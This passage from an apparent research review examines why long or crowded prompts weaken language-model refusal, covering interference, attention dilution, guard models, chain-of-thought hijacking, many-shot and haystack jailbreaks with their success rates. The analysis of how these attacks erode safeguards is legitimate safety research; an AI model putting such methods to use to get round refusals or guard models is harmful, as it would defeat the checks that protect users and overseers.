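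The refusal direction may be an exception to the mixed signs. It points from the average harmless request towards the average harmful one, so harmless content tends to score lower along it. Nineteen harmless questions might therefore all lower the reading, even though nobody chose them for that purpose. Blaming superposition for this would be misleading, however. If the direction measures the average harmfulness of the whole prompt, a low reading is accurate when only one question in twenty is harmful. The mistake would be using that average to decide whether to answer each question.

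### Interference in language models

The experiments on adversarial examples used toy networks and image classifiers. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) looked for similar effects in language models. They used sparse autoencoders to find pairs of features in Pythia-70M and GPT-2-Small with unrelated meanings but overlapping directions, then pushed the activations along one feature of each pair and checked whether the model became more likely to produce words associated with the other.

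The output did shift, and it shifted more when the features' directions overlapped more, even after the researchers accounted for any remaining similarity in meaning. The effect was much weaker in GPT-2-Small. The researchers also tested whether placing text that activates one feature before a prompt would shift the output towards the other feature. They report that interventions based on feature pairs found in both small models also worked on Llama-3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and on Gemma-2-9B.

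This is the most relevant experimental evidence for the second premise, because it shows unrelated concepts affecting one another inside language models, and some of the interventions used only text. It does not show that overlap caused all of the effects. A second method, which pushed the activations using individual words, had effects about ten times as large, but these no longer grew clearly with the overlap. Pushing with the target feature's own words worked less well than pushing with words for the unrelated feature. The team also selected the pairs and tuned the strength of each push, whereas the contents of a crowded prompt are not selected this way. They mainly measured the next word and did not test refusal.

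Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, used the angles between concepts to predict mistakes, without changing the activations. One of their tests used two-step questions, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*, and included only those for which the model could answer both steps separately. They gave the model each step as a separate prompt, recorded the resulting vectors and subtracted the average for similar prompts. They then used the angle between the two vectors to predict whether the model would fail on the combined question, without running the model on that question.

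Llama-3.2-3B did worse when the two vectors were more closely aligned. Across groups of questions sorted by alignment, the correlation between alignment and accuracy was −0.855. OLMo-7B and Qwen2.5-14B showed similar patterns. Averaging within groups removes much of the scatter, so these correlations look stronger than they would for single questions. But the alignment score also identified individual failures better than the models' overall error rates did.

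In a second test, the models had to recall facts in different languages. Lu and colleagues compared the vector for a fact stated in English with the main directions of the target language. More overlap between the two again predicted more mistakes. The exception was Chinese in Qwen2.5-14B, possibly because that model learned many facts directly in Chinese and does not have to combine a fact with a language.

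These results support the idea that concepts with similar directions are harder to combine. They do not show that adding more concepts increases the difficulty, because the score divides the total overlap by the number of features. Lu and colleagues did this so that a combination would not appear difficult merely because it involved more features. The score also ignores the sign of each overlap, which determines whether one feature strengthens or weakens the reading of another. Closely aligned concepts may be hard to combine for other reasons too. The team checked for several of these, such as command length and how often concepts had appeared together in training, but only in small networks that they had trained on an artificial task.

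The predicted failures are also failures of competence, such as giving the wrong birth year. For the overload hypothesis to hold, refusal would have to fail before competence does.

### From one vector to a whole prompt

Everything so far concerns features within a single vector. Embedding models, which search engines use to compare texts or images, put a whole input into one vector. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) tested such models on simple scenes with several objects. Replacing one object in the vector with another worked much less well when two objects in the scene shared properties. Interference between their features is a plausible explanation. With three objects, probes could still identify the contents with 91% to 93% accuracy, so the information had not disappeared.

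A chat model has a separate vector for each token, so the features of a sentence about poison and those of a sentence about gardening can interfere only where attention combines them in the same vector. A prompt with 1,000 concepts therefore doesn't necessarily produce a vector with 1,000 active features.

Attention also weakens the features it gathers, because its weights sum to one. Suppose a head attends equally to ten items, each contributing one feature of strength one, and one of those features signals harm. Each feature arrives with a strength of 0.1. In 4,096 dimensions, the interference from the other nine would be about 0.005, a twentieth of the harm signal's remaining strength. In this simple case, dilution does far more damage than interference. Models rescale a vector before each layer reads it, which could restore some of the signal's strength but would enlarge the interference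 by the same factor.

The case for interference is stronger inside the attention heads. As Stevinson and colleagues note, each head works in a much smaller space than the full residual stream. With 128 dimensions, a common size, the formula gives an error of 0.27 for ten active features, and the head would miss about 3% of the features present. For 100 active features, the error is 0.88 and the head would miss about 28%. These numbers assume that the head compresses all features at random. Training can teach a head to pick out the few directions it needs and discard the others, which would be useful in a head that detects harmful content. A model also has many heads, which can attend to different parts of the prompt.

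### Counting active features in real prompts

The size of the effect depends on how many features are active at the positions that matter and whether that number rises as a prompt includes more concepts. Three sets of measurements provide indirect evidence about this.

Llama Scope ran its autoencoders on texts of up to 8,192 tokens. The average number of active features per token rose from 50 to 55, and the reconstruction error rose by 12%. Under the random-direction formula, fewer than one feature in 100,000 would be missed at either count, so this increase would be harmless. However, Llama Scope had trained the autoencoders to use 50 features per token, so the count partly reflects that choice. A different design found around 150 active features in the same model, which would raise the miss rate to 0.4%. The count also excludes any features that the autoencoder failed to capture, which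 would be part of the reconstruction error.

*Gemma Scope* (2024), a similar set of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, gives results by position in the text. In the middle layer of the 9-billion-parameter model, the reconstruction error for the residual stream rose quickly over the first few tokens, then gradually levelled off. Later positions may contain more features than the autoencoder can express. If so, the levelling off suggests that the number of features does not keep growing with the length of the text.

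In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) estimated the intrinsic dimension of activations, roughly the number of independent ways they vary, without using autoencoders. It rose steadily with token position in two language models but stayed nearly constant in artificial data constructed to have the same statistics at every position. They conclude that activations become denser as context accumulates and that more concepts are needed to explain them.

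This seems to be the closest anyone has come to observing crowding directly, but the result could have another explanation. Lubana and colleagues estimated the dimension of the activations at each position across a collection of texts. Texts that begin similarly diverge as they continue, so their activations could spread over more dimensions even if the number of active features in each text stayed the same.

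All three studies varied the position in the text but did not control the number of concepts. A long essay about one subject can have as many tokens as a list of 50 unrelated questions. No published study appears to have counted active features, or measured the interference between them, while increasing the number of concepts in a prompt of fixed length. Without such a measurement, nobody knows whether a prompt with many concepts resembles the example with 100 active features, where interference hardly matters, or the one with 1,000.

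## Dilution of attention and of the refusal signal

Dilution is the main alternative explanation to interference. The model's representation of a harmful request would stay intact, but the request would receive a smaller share of attention as the prompt gains other content.

### The arithmetic of attention

An attention head sets its weights with softmax. It gives every token a score, takes the exponential of that score to get the token's raw weight, and divides each raw weight by the sum of all the raw weights.

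Suppose a prompt contains 20 harmful tokens, each with a raw weight of w, and n tokens of harmless filler, each with a raw weight of 1. The harmful tokens then receive this share of the head's attention:

share = 20w / (20w + n).

| Raw weight of each harmful token | Share beside 180 filler tokens | Share beside 30,000 filler tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.07% |
| 10 | 53% | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 87% |

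An attention head with a mild bias toward harmful content (w = 10) puts more than half of its attention on that content in the short prompt and almost none in the long one. A highly selective head (w = 10,000) still puts 87% of its attention there in the long prompt. Extra text therefore dilutes a head's attention to harmful content much less if the head is selective enough.

Because raw weights are exponentials, a moderate change in its scores can make a head far more selective. A raw weight of 10 means that harmful tokens score 2.3 points above filler. That lead would have to rise to 7.4 points for the harmful tokens to keep a 53% share beside 30,000 filler tokens. But a lead of 2.3 may be enough for the short prompts used in safety training, so training on them would do little to increase it. Dilution and gaps in safety training may therefore be two parts of the same explanation.

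If the filler adds nothing to the signal of harm, the signal a head passes on shrinks in proportion to the share. For the head with w = 10, it would be about 80 times weaker in the long prompt. But a model has many heads, and a few selective ones might carry enough of the signal for it to refuse.

### Guard models reading long texts

The most thorough test of dilution, *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026), used guard models. It placed short harmful and harmless texts among neutral passages from English Wikipedia, for a combined length of 256 to 32,768 words. It tested 15 guards, counting two models twice because each has a strict and a loose setting.

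On average, the guards caught 76% of the harmful texts at the shortest length and 25% at the longest, but the size of the drop varied widely. WildGuard fell from 86% to almost zero, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard fell only from 84% to 69%. Some of these failures were outputs with no valid verdict, which the team counted as errors. At the longest length, these made up about 40% of WildGuard's outputs and 36% of NemotronGuardV3's.

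To separate the effect of dilution from that of length, Chen, Wu and Hu also filled the same space with copies of the harmful text. Detection then fell only from 85% to 68%. Length alone therefore lowers detection somewhat, but most of the loss came from surrounding the harmful text with other text.

This control does not separate dilution from interference, because replacing the filler with copies removes the other concepts as well as the competition for attention. The guards' errors on harmless texts are more informative, because random interference should cause more false alarms and dilution should not. Between the shortest and longest inputs, the share of harmless texts that the guards labelled correctly rose by 1.3 points on average, and it rose for 11 of the 15 guards. This fits dilution better, but interference could still have pushed the guards consistently towards "safe", because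 the team had discarded any Wikipedia passage that a set of guard models labelled unsafe.

A gap in training could also explain much of the result, because developers train guards almost entirely on short texts. Unfamiliar length alone cannot account for the larger fall with the filler, since the copies were just as long. But a small harmful passage in a long harmless text is also unfamiliar to the guards, and the copies do not control for that.

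Detection also fell with filler from sources other than Wikipedia. In six of the guards, it dropped by 41 points with real conversations, 35 with computer code and 33 with Chinese text. Filler on the same subject as the harmful text lowered detection by about two to four points less than random filler did. Chen, Wu and Hu suggest that related text keeps the model's representations of risk active, which would fit the overlap between danger-related features in Llama Scope. In the memory tests by Hong and colleagues, by contrast, similar sentences did extra damage, but those sentences offered plausible wrong answers to a question.

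The guards also found harmful text more easily at the beginning or end than in the middle. For prompts, this advantage grew from 7 points at 256 words to 31 points at 16,384 words. The amount of filler was the same wherever the harmful text appeared, so the number of competing tokens cannot explain the difference.

### From attention to verdict

Chen, Wu and Hu then measured how much attention six of the guards gave to the harmful text from the last position of the input, where a guard produces its verdict. Averaged over all heads and layers, this share fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 between the shortest and longest inputs. The input had grown 128-fold, so attention fell much less than it would have if the heads had treated all tokens alike. When copies of the harmful text filled the space, its share of attention rose.

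The next measurement was the margin between each guard's score for "unsafe" and its score for "safe". A positive margin means the guard flags the text. With harmless filler, the average margin on harmful texts shrank in all six guards, and in several of them the margins for many texts ended up below zero. With copies, the margin stayed stable or rose slightly in most of the guards.

The proposed chain is therefore that less attention leads to a smaller margin, which leads to more misses. Because all three change with length, they could move together without affecting one another. The team calculated partial correlations, which remove the trend with length, across 48 combinations of guard and length:

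- attention and margin: 0.65
- margin and detection rate: 0.83
- attention and detection rate: 0.56

These figures are weaker support than they appear. After the trend with length is removed, much of the remaining variation is between the six guards, so the 48 combinations are far from independent. The correlations may largely reflect that better guards attend more to harmful text. The team describes the evidence as consistent with the chain, not as proof of cause.

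The 5% of attention heads that attended most to the harmful text supplied 28% to 52% of all the attention it received. The most selective heads were mostly in the middle and later layers, and they stayed selective as the text got longer.

To learn where these heads came from, the team compared each guard with the general model it was built from. Mostly the same heads attended to the harmful text in both, but at the longest length the guard's leading heads gave that text 1.8 to 5.3 times as much attention as the general model's did. Training a model as a guard seems to strengthen selective heads that already exist, which suggests that training on longer texts could strengthen them further.

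### The refusal signal during long reasoning

In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao and colleagues studied dilution in chat models that write out their reasoning before answering. Unlike guard models, which classify a text, these models have to decide whether to answer it. Attacks that led them through long harmless reasoning succeeded on 94% to 100% of 100 harmful requests to Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4 Mini, Grok 3 Mini and Claude 4 Sonnet. These rates do not isolate the effect of reasoning length, because the attack also adapted its prompts to each model's replies.

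In a smaller experiment, the open model s1-32B complied with 27% of harmful requests when the researchers cut its reasoning to a short placeholder, 51% when it reasoned normally and 80% when they encouraged it to reason for longer. This is not a clean test of dilution either, since the reasoning was presumably about the harmful request itself. Raising GPT-5-mini's reasoning effort had no clear effect. The attack succeeded on 72%, 76% and 68% of 50 requests at minimal, low and high effort, although the effort setting does not directly control the length of the reasoning.

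The more direct evidence comes from Zhao and colleagues, who measured the refusal signal in Qwen3-14B along the direction they had already shown to control refusal in this model. They made six versions of a long passage of harmless puzzle reasoning, from about 1,000 to 47,000 tokens, by cutting text from the middle so that the beginning and end stayed the same. They combined these versions with harmless requests, plain harmful requests and harmful requests in a well-known jailbreak wording, then measured the signal at the last token.

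The signal was close to zero in the early layers and became pronounced only after about layer 15. It weakened as the reasoning grew longer for both kinds of harmful request, especially in the late layers, but changed little for harmless requests. The same pattern appeared less clearly in GPT-OSS-20B between 1,000 and 8,000 tokens. Zhao and colleagues call this refusal dilution and propose that the model complies once the signal drops below a threshold.

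The comparison is fairly well controlled because only the middle was cut, and the signal it measures has been shown to affect refusal. But the signal was measured at the last token, which belonged to the puzzle reasoning, before the model had turned to the request. A signal that is weak at that point may not stay weak when the model begins its answer. The measurements also do not show where the threshold is.

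To connect the weaker signal with attention, the team compared how much attention two parts of the prompt received:

attention ratio = attention to the harmful request / attention to the puzzle.

The ratio fell 17%, from 0.190 with 1,000 tokens of reasoning to 0.158 with 4,000. These lengths cover only a small part of the range over which the team measured the refusal signal.

The ratio is also an odd measure of dilution, because extra tokens alone do not change it. If a head's scores for the prompt stay the same, softmax reduces the attention shares of the request and the puzzle by the same factor as the reasoning gets longer. A falling ratio therefore means that the heads' scores have shifted from the request towards the puzzle. The model may be attending to whatever its current task requires, in addition to any loss from the larger number of tokens. Attention maps for ten successful attacks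 are closer to the basic idea of dilution. They show that when the model began its harmful answer, it attended mostly to the harmless reasoning and very little to the request.

### Losing attention without adding length

Attention can also move away from a harmful request without the prompt getting longer. Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, studied four open chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They divided the attention that a harmful request received inside a jailbreak prompt by the attention it received alone. A ratio of 1 would mean that the surrounding text had not reduced attention to the request.

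One attack optimised 60 tokens of text placed after the request. In Gemma2-9B, the median ratio across all heads fell from about 0.8 to 0.3 during optimisation. The number of added tokens stayed at 60, so changes in their content must have caused this fall. In terms of the earlier formula, the attack changed the tokens' raw weights but not n.

Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern with two other attacks, one that refines the wording around the request and one that uses many-shot prompts. They replaced part of the surrounding text with a placeholder letter and then restored it in stages. As they restored more, the attacks succeeded more often and the request received less attention. However, any meaningful text might draw more attention than a row of placeholder letters. A control that replaced the placeholders with ordinary harmless text of the same length would make the comparison more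 convincing.

These results broaden the explanation but weaken its link to load. If 60 well-chosen tokens can draw away most of the attention, a prompt does not need to be crowded to have this effect. If a long prompt succeeds, its wording may have contributed as much as its length.

### The tipping-point model

In a mathematical model from George Washington University, the content of the added text also matters more than its amount. The model reached the news in October 2026 through several reports, including Townsend's *Formula Predicts When AI Chatbots Are at Risk of Turning Bad* (2026). The reports draw on a series of papers by two physicists. The first, Johnson and Huo's *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (2025), attributed sudden changes in a language model's output to attention spreading so thin that it snaps.

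In the later version, described in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, Johnson and Huo (2026) reduce a language model to a single effective attention head and each phrase to a single vector. Let A be the prompt, B a desirable output and D an undesirable one. The head forms a weighted average of the conversation so far, and the next output is B or D, whichever has the larger dot product with that average. A dot product measures how closely two vectors point the same way, multiplied by their lengths.

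Suppose the model has already produced n desirable phrases. Leaving out a scaling constant, the prompt has a raw weight of e^(A·B) and each desirable phrase has a raw weight of e^(B·B). The output switches to D when

e^(A·B) × (A·D − A·B) + n × e^(B·B) × (B·D − B·B) > 0.

If the prompt is closer to D than to B, the first term is positive and the switch happens immediately. If the prompt favours B, the output starts well. It can still switch later if B·D is larger than B·B, which is possible when D has a longer vector than B. Each new desirable phrase then moves the average slightly towards an undesirable one. Solving for n gives the tipping point:

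n* = [e^(A·B) × (A·B − A·D)] / [e^(B·B) × (B·D − B·B)],

rounded up to a whole number.

Any other phrase F in the conversation adds a term e^(F·B) × (F·D − F·B) to the first inequality. This term is zero if F is equally close to B and D, so in this model filler can change the tipping point only if it is closer to one of them. No amount of neutral filler can change it, because neutral filler dilutes the support for both outputs equally.

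With the vectors that Johnson and Huo use as an illustration, the formula gives a switch after two desirable phrases when there are two copies of the prompt and nothing else. Adding two phrases that lean towards D brings the switch forward to one desirable phrase, and adding two that lean away from D delays it to four. Neutral text narrows the gap between desirable and undesirable outputs, so it could still make an undesirable output more likely when a model chooses its words partly at random.

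The tests of the formula are small. The February 2026 paper used it to predict whether a switch would be immediate or delayed in six models with 124 to 410 million parameters. The formula was right in 16 of 18 cases, but always guessing "immediate" would have been right in 13. In *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (2026), Johnson and Huo added the 12-billion-parameter Pythia-12B and reported 19 correct predictions out of 21. These 21 cases came from putting three questions, such as whether the Earth is flat, to seven models.

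The models were versions of GPT-2, Pythia and OPT, which were not trained to refuse, so the tests concern false or unpleasant statements rather than a loss of refusal. Johnson and Huo accept that safety training could move B and D far enough apart to prevent a switch in a given case, but argue that it cannot remove the underlying competition.

Johnson and Huo's analysis of real conversations is more relevant to load. It covers 207,443 chatbot replies from 3,278 conversations with 19 people whom chatbot use had harmed. The share of undesirable content earlier in a conversation strongly predicted whether the next reply would be undesirable, with an odds ratio of 4.7, where 1 means no association. The odds ratio for conversation length was 1.04. They conclude that length did not weaken the chatbots' safety behaviour. The data support that conclusion for this small group of users, but they cannot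 show that earlier undesirable content caused later undesirable content, because some people may have kept returning to dangerous subjects.

### Does lost attention cause the failure?

A common objection to this kind of research is that attention weights need not show what causes an output. A token with a large weight can contribute little if its value vector is small or irrelevant to the output. Information also moves between positions in the early layers, so tokens after the request may already encode its harmfulness before the layers that determine whether the model refuses. The last position could then get this information from those tokens without attending to the request itself. The attention pattern could also be a result of compliance rather than its cause, since a model that has begun to comply may attend to the text that helps it write the answer.

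Settling these points requires interventions, not just correlations. Chen, Wu and Hu first changed which parts of the input were visible to six guards, using texts of at least 8,192 words. The guards caught 48% of the harmful inputs when the full text was visible and 70% when only the harmful passage was. When only the same amount of random filler was visible, they flagged 24%, so shortening the input was not enough to restore detection. The 24% also suggests that the guards flagged some of the long harmful texts without detecting the harmful passage.

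Hiding the filler removes its content as well as the attention it draws, so this test has the same weakness as the test with copies. The team's second intervention left the text unchanged. In the 5% of heads most selective for harmful content, they multiplied the attention from the final position to that content. Multiplying it by two, four and eight raised detection by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points respectively. The same change to an equal number of random heads slightly lowered detection.

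This is the best answer to the objection, because only attention changed and larger changes had larger effects. It shows that attention in these heads influences the verdict. But it recovered less than a third of the 22 points that the guards gained when they saw only the harmful passage, even though the eightfold increase exceeded the average loss of attention. The rest may depend on the other 95% of heads or on attention at earlier positions, neither of which the team changed, or it may come from interference or another cause.

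The interventions on chat models are less conclusive. Zhao and colleagues identified 60 heads in Qwen3-14B whose attention ratio fell most consistently as the reasoning got longer. Disabling six of these heads weakened the refusal signal more than disabling six random ones, and those in layers 15 to 23 had a larger effect than those in later layers. These heads evidently help produce the signal. But disabling a head removes everything it does, not just its attention to the harmful request. The test also measured only the refusal signal, not whether the model complied.

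Hu and colleagues directly sharpened attention in chat models, so that the highest-scoring tokens in the prompt received a larger share of it. This made jailbreaks less successful, and the researchers give two possible reasons. Sharper attention might make the model focus on the harmful request again and refuse it. It might also make the model focus on the surrounding text, so that it misses the request and writes something harmless. Only the first explanation would support the idea that the jailbreaks had worked by diluting attention.

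A stronger test would raise the model's attention only to the harmful request in a long, otherwise ordinary prompt. If dilution were responsible, both the refusal signal and the refusal should return. The reverse test would lower attention to the same request in a short prompt, with no filler to interfere, and check whether the model began to comply.

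## Long prompts and prompts with many examples

Dilution should be strongest in long prompts. The best-known jailbreak that relies on length is many-shot jailbreaking, in which an attacker fills a prompt with invented dialogues where an assistant answers harmful questions, then adds the question they want answered. The prompt loads the model with a lot of text and often many subjects, but it also gives the model a pattern to continue, which alone could explain why the attack works.

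### A power law in the number of examples

Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, tested the attack on models of the time, including Claude 2.0, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Claude 2.0 resisted prompts with five examples but consistently gave harmful answers after 256. To follow the change in between, the team measured how probable a particular harmful answer was after n examples. On average,

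−log P = C × n^(−α) + K.

P is the probability of the harmful answer, and −log P falls to zero as that answer becomes certain. C sets the starting level, α sets how fast −log P falls as examples accumulate, and K is its lower limit. The table shows an example with the made-up values C = 10, α = 0.5 and K = 0.

| Examples | −log P | Probability of the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.005% |
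| 4 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 16 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 64 | 1.25 | 29% |
| 256 | 0.625 | 54% |

Every fourfold increase in examples halves −log P, and repeated increases take the answer from almost impossible to more likely than not. A success rate that seems to rise suddenly is therefore not evidence that the prompt has exceeded some capacity. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) found the same law in Llama-3.1-8B, but they could flatten its slope with further training, while Anil's team could not.

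Anil and colleagues suspected that the attack uses the same ability as in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt. Models' improvement on harmless tasks, such as trivia and common-sense questions, followed the same kind of power law. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) found that large numbers of ordinary examples could also overcome biases a model had acquired in pretraining.

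Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models needed fewer examples before they gave harmful answers, because they learned faster from the prompt. If overload were the cause, larger models should have needed more examples, assuming they have more capacity, as they mostly did in the binding tests. This is probably the best argument that the 2024 attack did not work by overloading the model. The shape of the curve is weaker evidence, since many processes produce power laws.

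Variety does not separate the two explanations. Examples about discrimination alone did not get Claude 2.0 to answer requests about deception, but examples from every category except deception did. Varied examples may teach a more general rule, or they may crowd the prompt with more concepts. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) works out the first possibility for prompts that combine text and images. It treats the model as undecided between a safe and a harmful way of responding:

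log odds of the harmful way = log odds before the examples + evidence from the examples.

Safety training makes the starting odds of a harmful answer very low. Each harmful example in the prompt adds evidence that raises those odds, but near-duplicates add less because they repeat earlier examples.

Some evidence also comes from models' internal activations. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, tracked the activation at the last token of a harmful request in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. With one example before the request, the activation lay among those of harmful prompts. With 2, 4 and 8 examples it moved steadily away from these, and with 16 it lay among those of harmless prompts.

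They interpret the drift as a temporary form of fine-tuning, and show mathematically that small training steps on the same examples would shift activations in a similar way. But their main analysis doesn't compare these examples with harmless ones or plain filler. Dilution could also gradually weaken the signal of harm, so the drift alone doesn't show that the model is learning.

### What the rival explanations predict

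The explanations are easier to tell apart when the prompt contains nothing harmful to imitate. The table shows the expected effect on attack success if each explanation were the only cause.

| What fills the prompt | Learning from examples | Overload with concepts | Dilution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied harmful examples | Large rise | Large rise | Small rise, because the filler is itself harmful |
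| Varied harmless examples | Small rise | Large rise | Large rise |
| One harmless example repeated | Small rise | Little or no rise | Large rise |
| Meaningless text | No rise | Little or no rise | Large rise |

Harmless examples could still teach the model to answer every question, because every question in them gets an answer. Continuous prose avoids this problem because it has no exchanges to imitate. The dilution column is based on the assumption that the model attends to the filler, but it may not attend to repeated or meaningless text.

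In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran nearly all of these comparisons. They filled prompts of up to about 128,000 tokens with harmful or harmless question-and-answer pairs, a single pair repeated, essays, or meaningless Latin-like placeholder text. The tests used 50 harmful requests that models had refused when given them alone.

Most of the runs began with an instruction to play a role without safety rules, so they measure how filler changes the success of another jailbreak, not what filler does by itself. The table gives the success rates for two models at about 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, all with this instruction.

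| What fills the prompt | Llama-3.1-70B, 64,000 | Llama-3.1-70B, 128,000 | Qwen2.5-7B, 64,000 | Qwen2.5-7B, 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied harmful pairs | 4% | 85% | 7% | 87% |
| Varied harmless pairs | 0% | 33% | 19% | 71% |
| Essays | 17% | 15% | 10% | 68% |
| One harmful pair repeated | 1% | 79% | 3% | 4% |
| One harmless pair repeated | 21% | 85% | 5% | 8% |
| Meaningless pairs | 0% | 76% | 10% | 10% |
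| Meaningless prose | 29% | 95% | 14% | 18% |

The results for Qwen2.5-7B are close to what overload predicts. At full length, varied and meaningful text raised the attack success rate to between 68% and 87%, whether or not the text was harmful, while repeated or meaningless text left it below 20%. Learning from examples cannot explain the result for essays. Dilution could explain the whole pattern if this model largely ignores repeated and meaningless text.

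The results for Llama-3.1-70B match none of the predictions. Meaningless prose and a repeated harmless pair worked at least as well as varied harmful examples, and essays worked worst. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to at most 5% of requests at full prompt length, whatever filled the prompt. Model size had no consistent effect. Llama-3.1-70B was far more vulnerable than Llama-3.1-8B, but Qwen2.5-72B was far less vulnerable than Qwen2.5-7B.

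### Success does not rise steadily with length

The success rate does not rise or fall steadily as prompts get longer. In Llama-3.1-70B, the success rate with essays rose from 3% at about 500 tokens to 91% at about 8,000, then fell to 15% at full length. With varied harmful examples, it was 49% after two examples, zero after 16 and 85% after 512. Kim, Lee and colleagues describe an early peak, a decline, and a rebound close to the longest prompt the model accepts in many of the models they tested.

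The early peak probably depends on the role-play instruction. With an ordinary instruction, varied harmful examples had almost no effect on Llama-3.1-70B until the number of examples rose from 256 to 512, when the success rate jumped from 4% to 78%. The rate rose from 10% to 92% on Qwen2.5-7B but never exceeded 2% on Llama-3.1-8B. Perhaps a little filler helps to hide a suspicious instruction, but a lot of it weakens the instruction's effect.

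The rebound depends more on length than on the number of examples. On Llama-3.1-70B, prompts of about 128,000 tokens succeeded 80% to 88% of the time, whether they contained 128 long examples, 512 medium ones or 2,048 short ones. Prompts with 128 medium examples, a quarter of that length, succeeded 4% of the time. A single power law in the number of examples cannot describe this. The jump comes near the limit of the context window, where models have probably had little safety training, and this is a plausible cause.

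Kim, Lee and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that length is the main factor and content matters little. At the same full length, the success rate ranged from 15% to 95% in one model and from 4% to 87% in another, depending on the content. Chen, Wu and Hu similarly found that length reduced detection in guard models much less than surrounding the harmful text with other material did.

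Results for Gemini 1.5 Pro give more reason to doubt that a prompt's length alone is enough to weaken safety behaviour. With the model's optional safety filters off and the role-play instruction in place, the attack success rate rose from 14% with no examples to 46% with four varied harmful examples, but was 31% with 512. Repeating one harmful example 512 times lowered the rate to under 1%.

The judge, GPT-4o, had instructions to treat almost every request as harmful and decide whether the model had accepted it, so it may have counted some useless answers as successes. The team reports that the judge was 96% accurate, but that figure comes from a sample of harmful questions and answers from existing datasets, which may not resemble what models write at the limit of their context window.

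The study also shows why Anil's measure can be misleading. In Llama-3.1-8B, a given harmful answer became steadily more probable as the prompt included more examples, but the model still refused nearly every request. An answer can become thousands of times more likely and still be much less likely than a refusal. Agarwal and colleagues likewise found that the probabilities a model gives to the right words are a limited guide to its performance on harmless tasks.

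Before its training as an assistant, Llama-3.1-8B was more vulnerable after harmful examples than after harmless ones. That training reduced the effect of harmful examples but increased the effect of harmless ones. Meta had trained the model specifically against many-shot attacks, which may have taught it to resist harmful examples but not to refuse harmful requests that follow long harmless text.

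### A harmful request in a harmless haystack

Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested harmless filler without the role-play instruction in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*. They put a plainly worded harmful request before a long series of harmless passages on related subjects, all written by a language model. They asked the tested model to base its answer on these passages, so the request also looked somewhat like a reading task.

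They used 80 requests. They measured the attack success rate, as scored by a classifier, and the non-refusal rate, which is the share of answers that do not begin with a standard refusal phrase.

| Model | Success without added text | Success with long harmless text | Success with many harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24% | 59% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24% | 43% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23% | 29% | 50% |
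| Mistral-7B | 58% | 55% | 13% |

The rise is clear in the first two models, and learning from harmful examples cannot explain it. In Gemini 2.0 Flash, the increase is only about five requests. Mistral refused less often as the text grew but also carried out slightly fewer requests, which suggests it was becoming less capable as well as less likely to refuse. Harmless text worked better than harmful examples in every model except Gemini.

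In Llama-3.1-8B, passages related to the request raised attack success much more than irrelevant web-page code did. Shah and colleagues suggest that related text draws attention away from the request, whereas the model ignores irrelevant code. However, related text may also help a model write a fuller answer, even if the text doesn't contain the harmful details, and code differs from prose in more than its subject. In guard models, by contrast, filler on the same subject lowered detection slightly less than random filler did.

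The position of the request also mattered. In 20,000 tokens of text, both models tested this way gave harmful answers most often when the request came at the beginning. As the request moved towards the end, Llama-3.1 gave steadily fewer harmful answers and refused steadily more often. Qwen2.5 refused least when the request was in the middle, but it also gave the fewest harmful answers there, apparently because it often missed the request.

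The amount of text was the same in every position, so neither length nor the number of concepts can explain these differences. Attention never draws on later tokens, so text that follows the request cannot corrupt the vectors at the request's tokens. Any overload that text causes must occur afterwards, when the model gathers information from the whole prompt to begin its answer.

Shah and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that models are usually trained to refuse immediately after a request, so thousands of words between the request and the reply make the situation unfamiliar. These prompts state the request in one place. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) found that 15 leading models were less likely to refuse when they instead had to piece a harmful goal together from scattered fragments, particularly in longer prompts.

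### When refusals change for other reasons

A long prompt can also make refusals more common. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) studied agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps with tools such as a search engine. They padded harmless and harmful tasks with up to 200,000 tokens and measured how often each agent refused and how much of each task it completed. All the tools were simulated.

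With random tokens after the task, the four models behaved very differently:

- **GPT-4.1-nano** refused about 5% of harmful tasks without padding and nearly 40% with 200,000 tokens. Its score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%.
- **Grok 4 Fast** refused about 80% without padding. The paper's abstract puts the rate at 200,000 tokens at about 10%, while its results section says it was half the original rate. By then the model could not complete even harmless tasks.
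- **DeepSeek-V3.1** refused slightly less often with moderate padding and completed more harmful tasks. Its refusals then jumped near the limit of its context window.
- **GPT-5** refused most harmful tasks, and its refusal rate did not fall as padding increased.

Refusal rates alone would suggest that padding made GPT-4.1-nano safer and Grok 4 Fast more dangerous. To see why that is wrong, suppose that a refused task scores zero. Then

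harm score = (1 − refusal rate) × (average score on the tasks the model does not refuse).

For GPT-4.1-nano, the share of harmful tasks it did not refuse fell from about 95% to 60%. That alone would have lowered the harm score by a little over a third, but the score fell by about two thirds. Its average score on the tasks it did not refuse must therefore have fallen by nearly half, much like its score on harmless tasks. Much of the apparent gain in safety was a loss of competence. Grok 4 Fast refused fewer harmful tasks, but its average score on those it did not refuse fell almost to zero, so fewer refusals did not lead to more completed harm.

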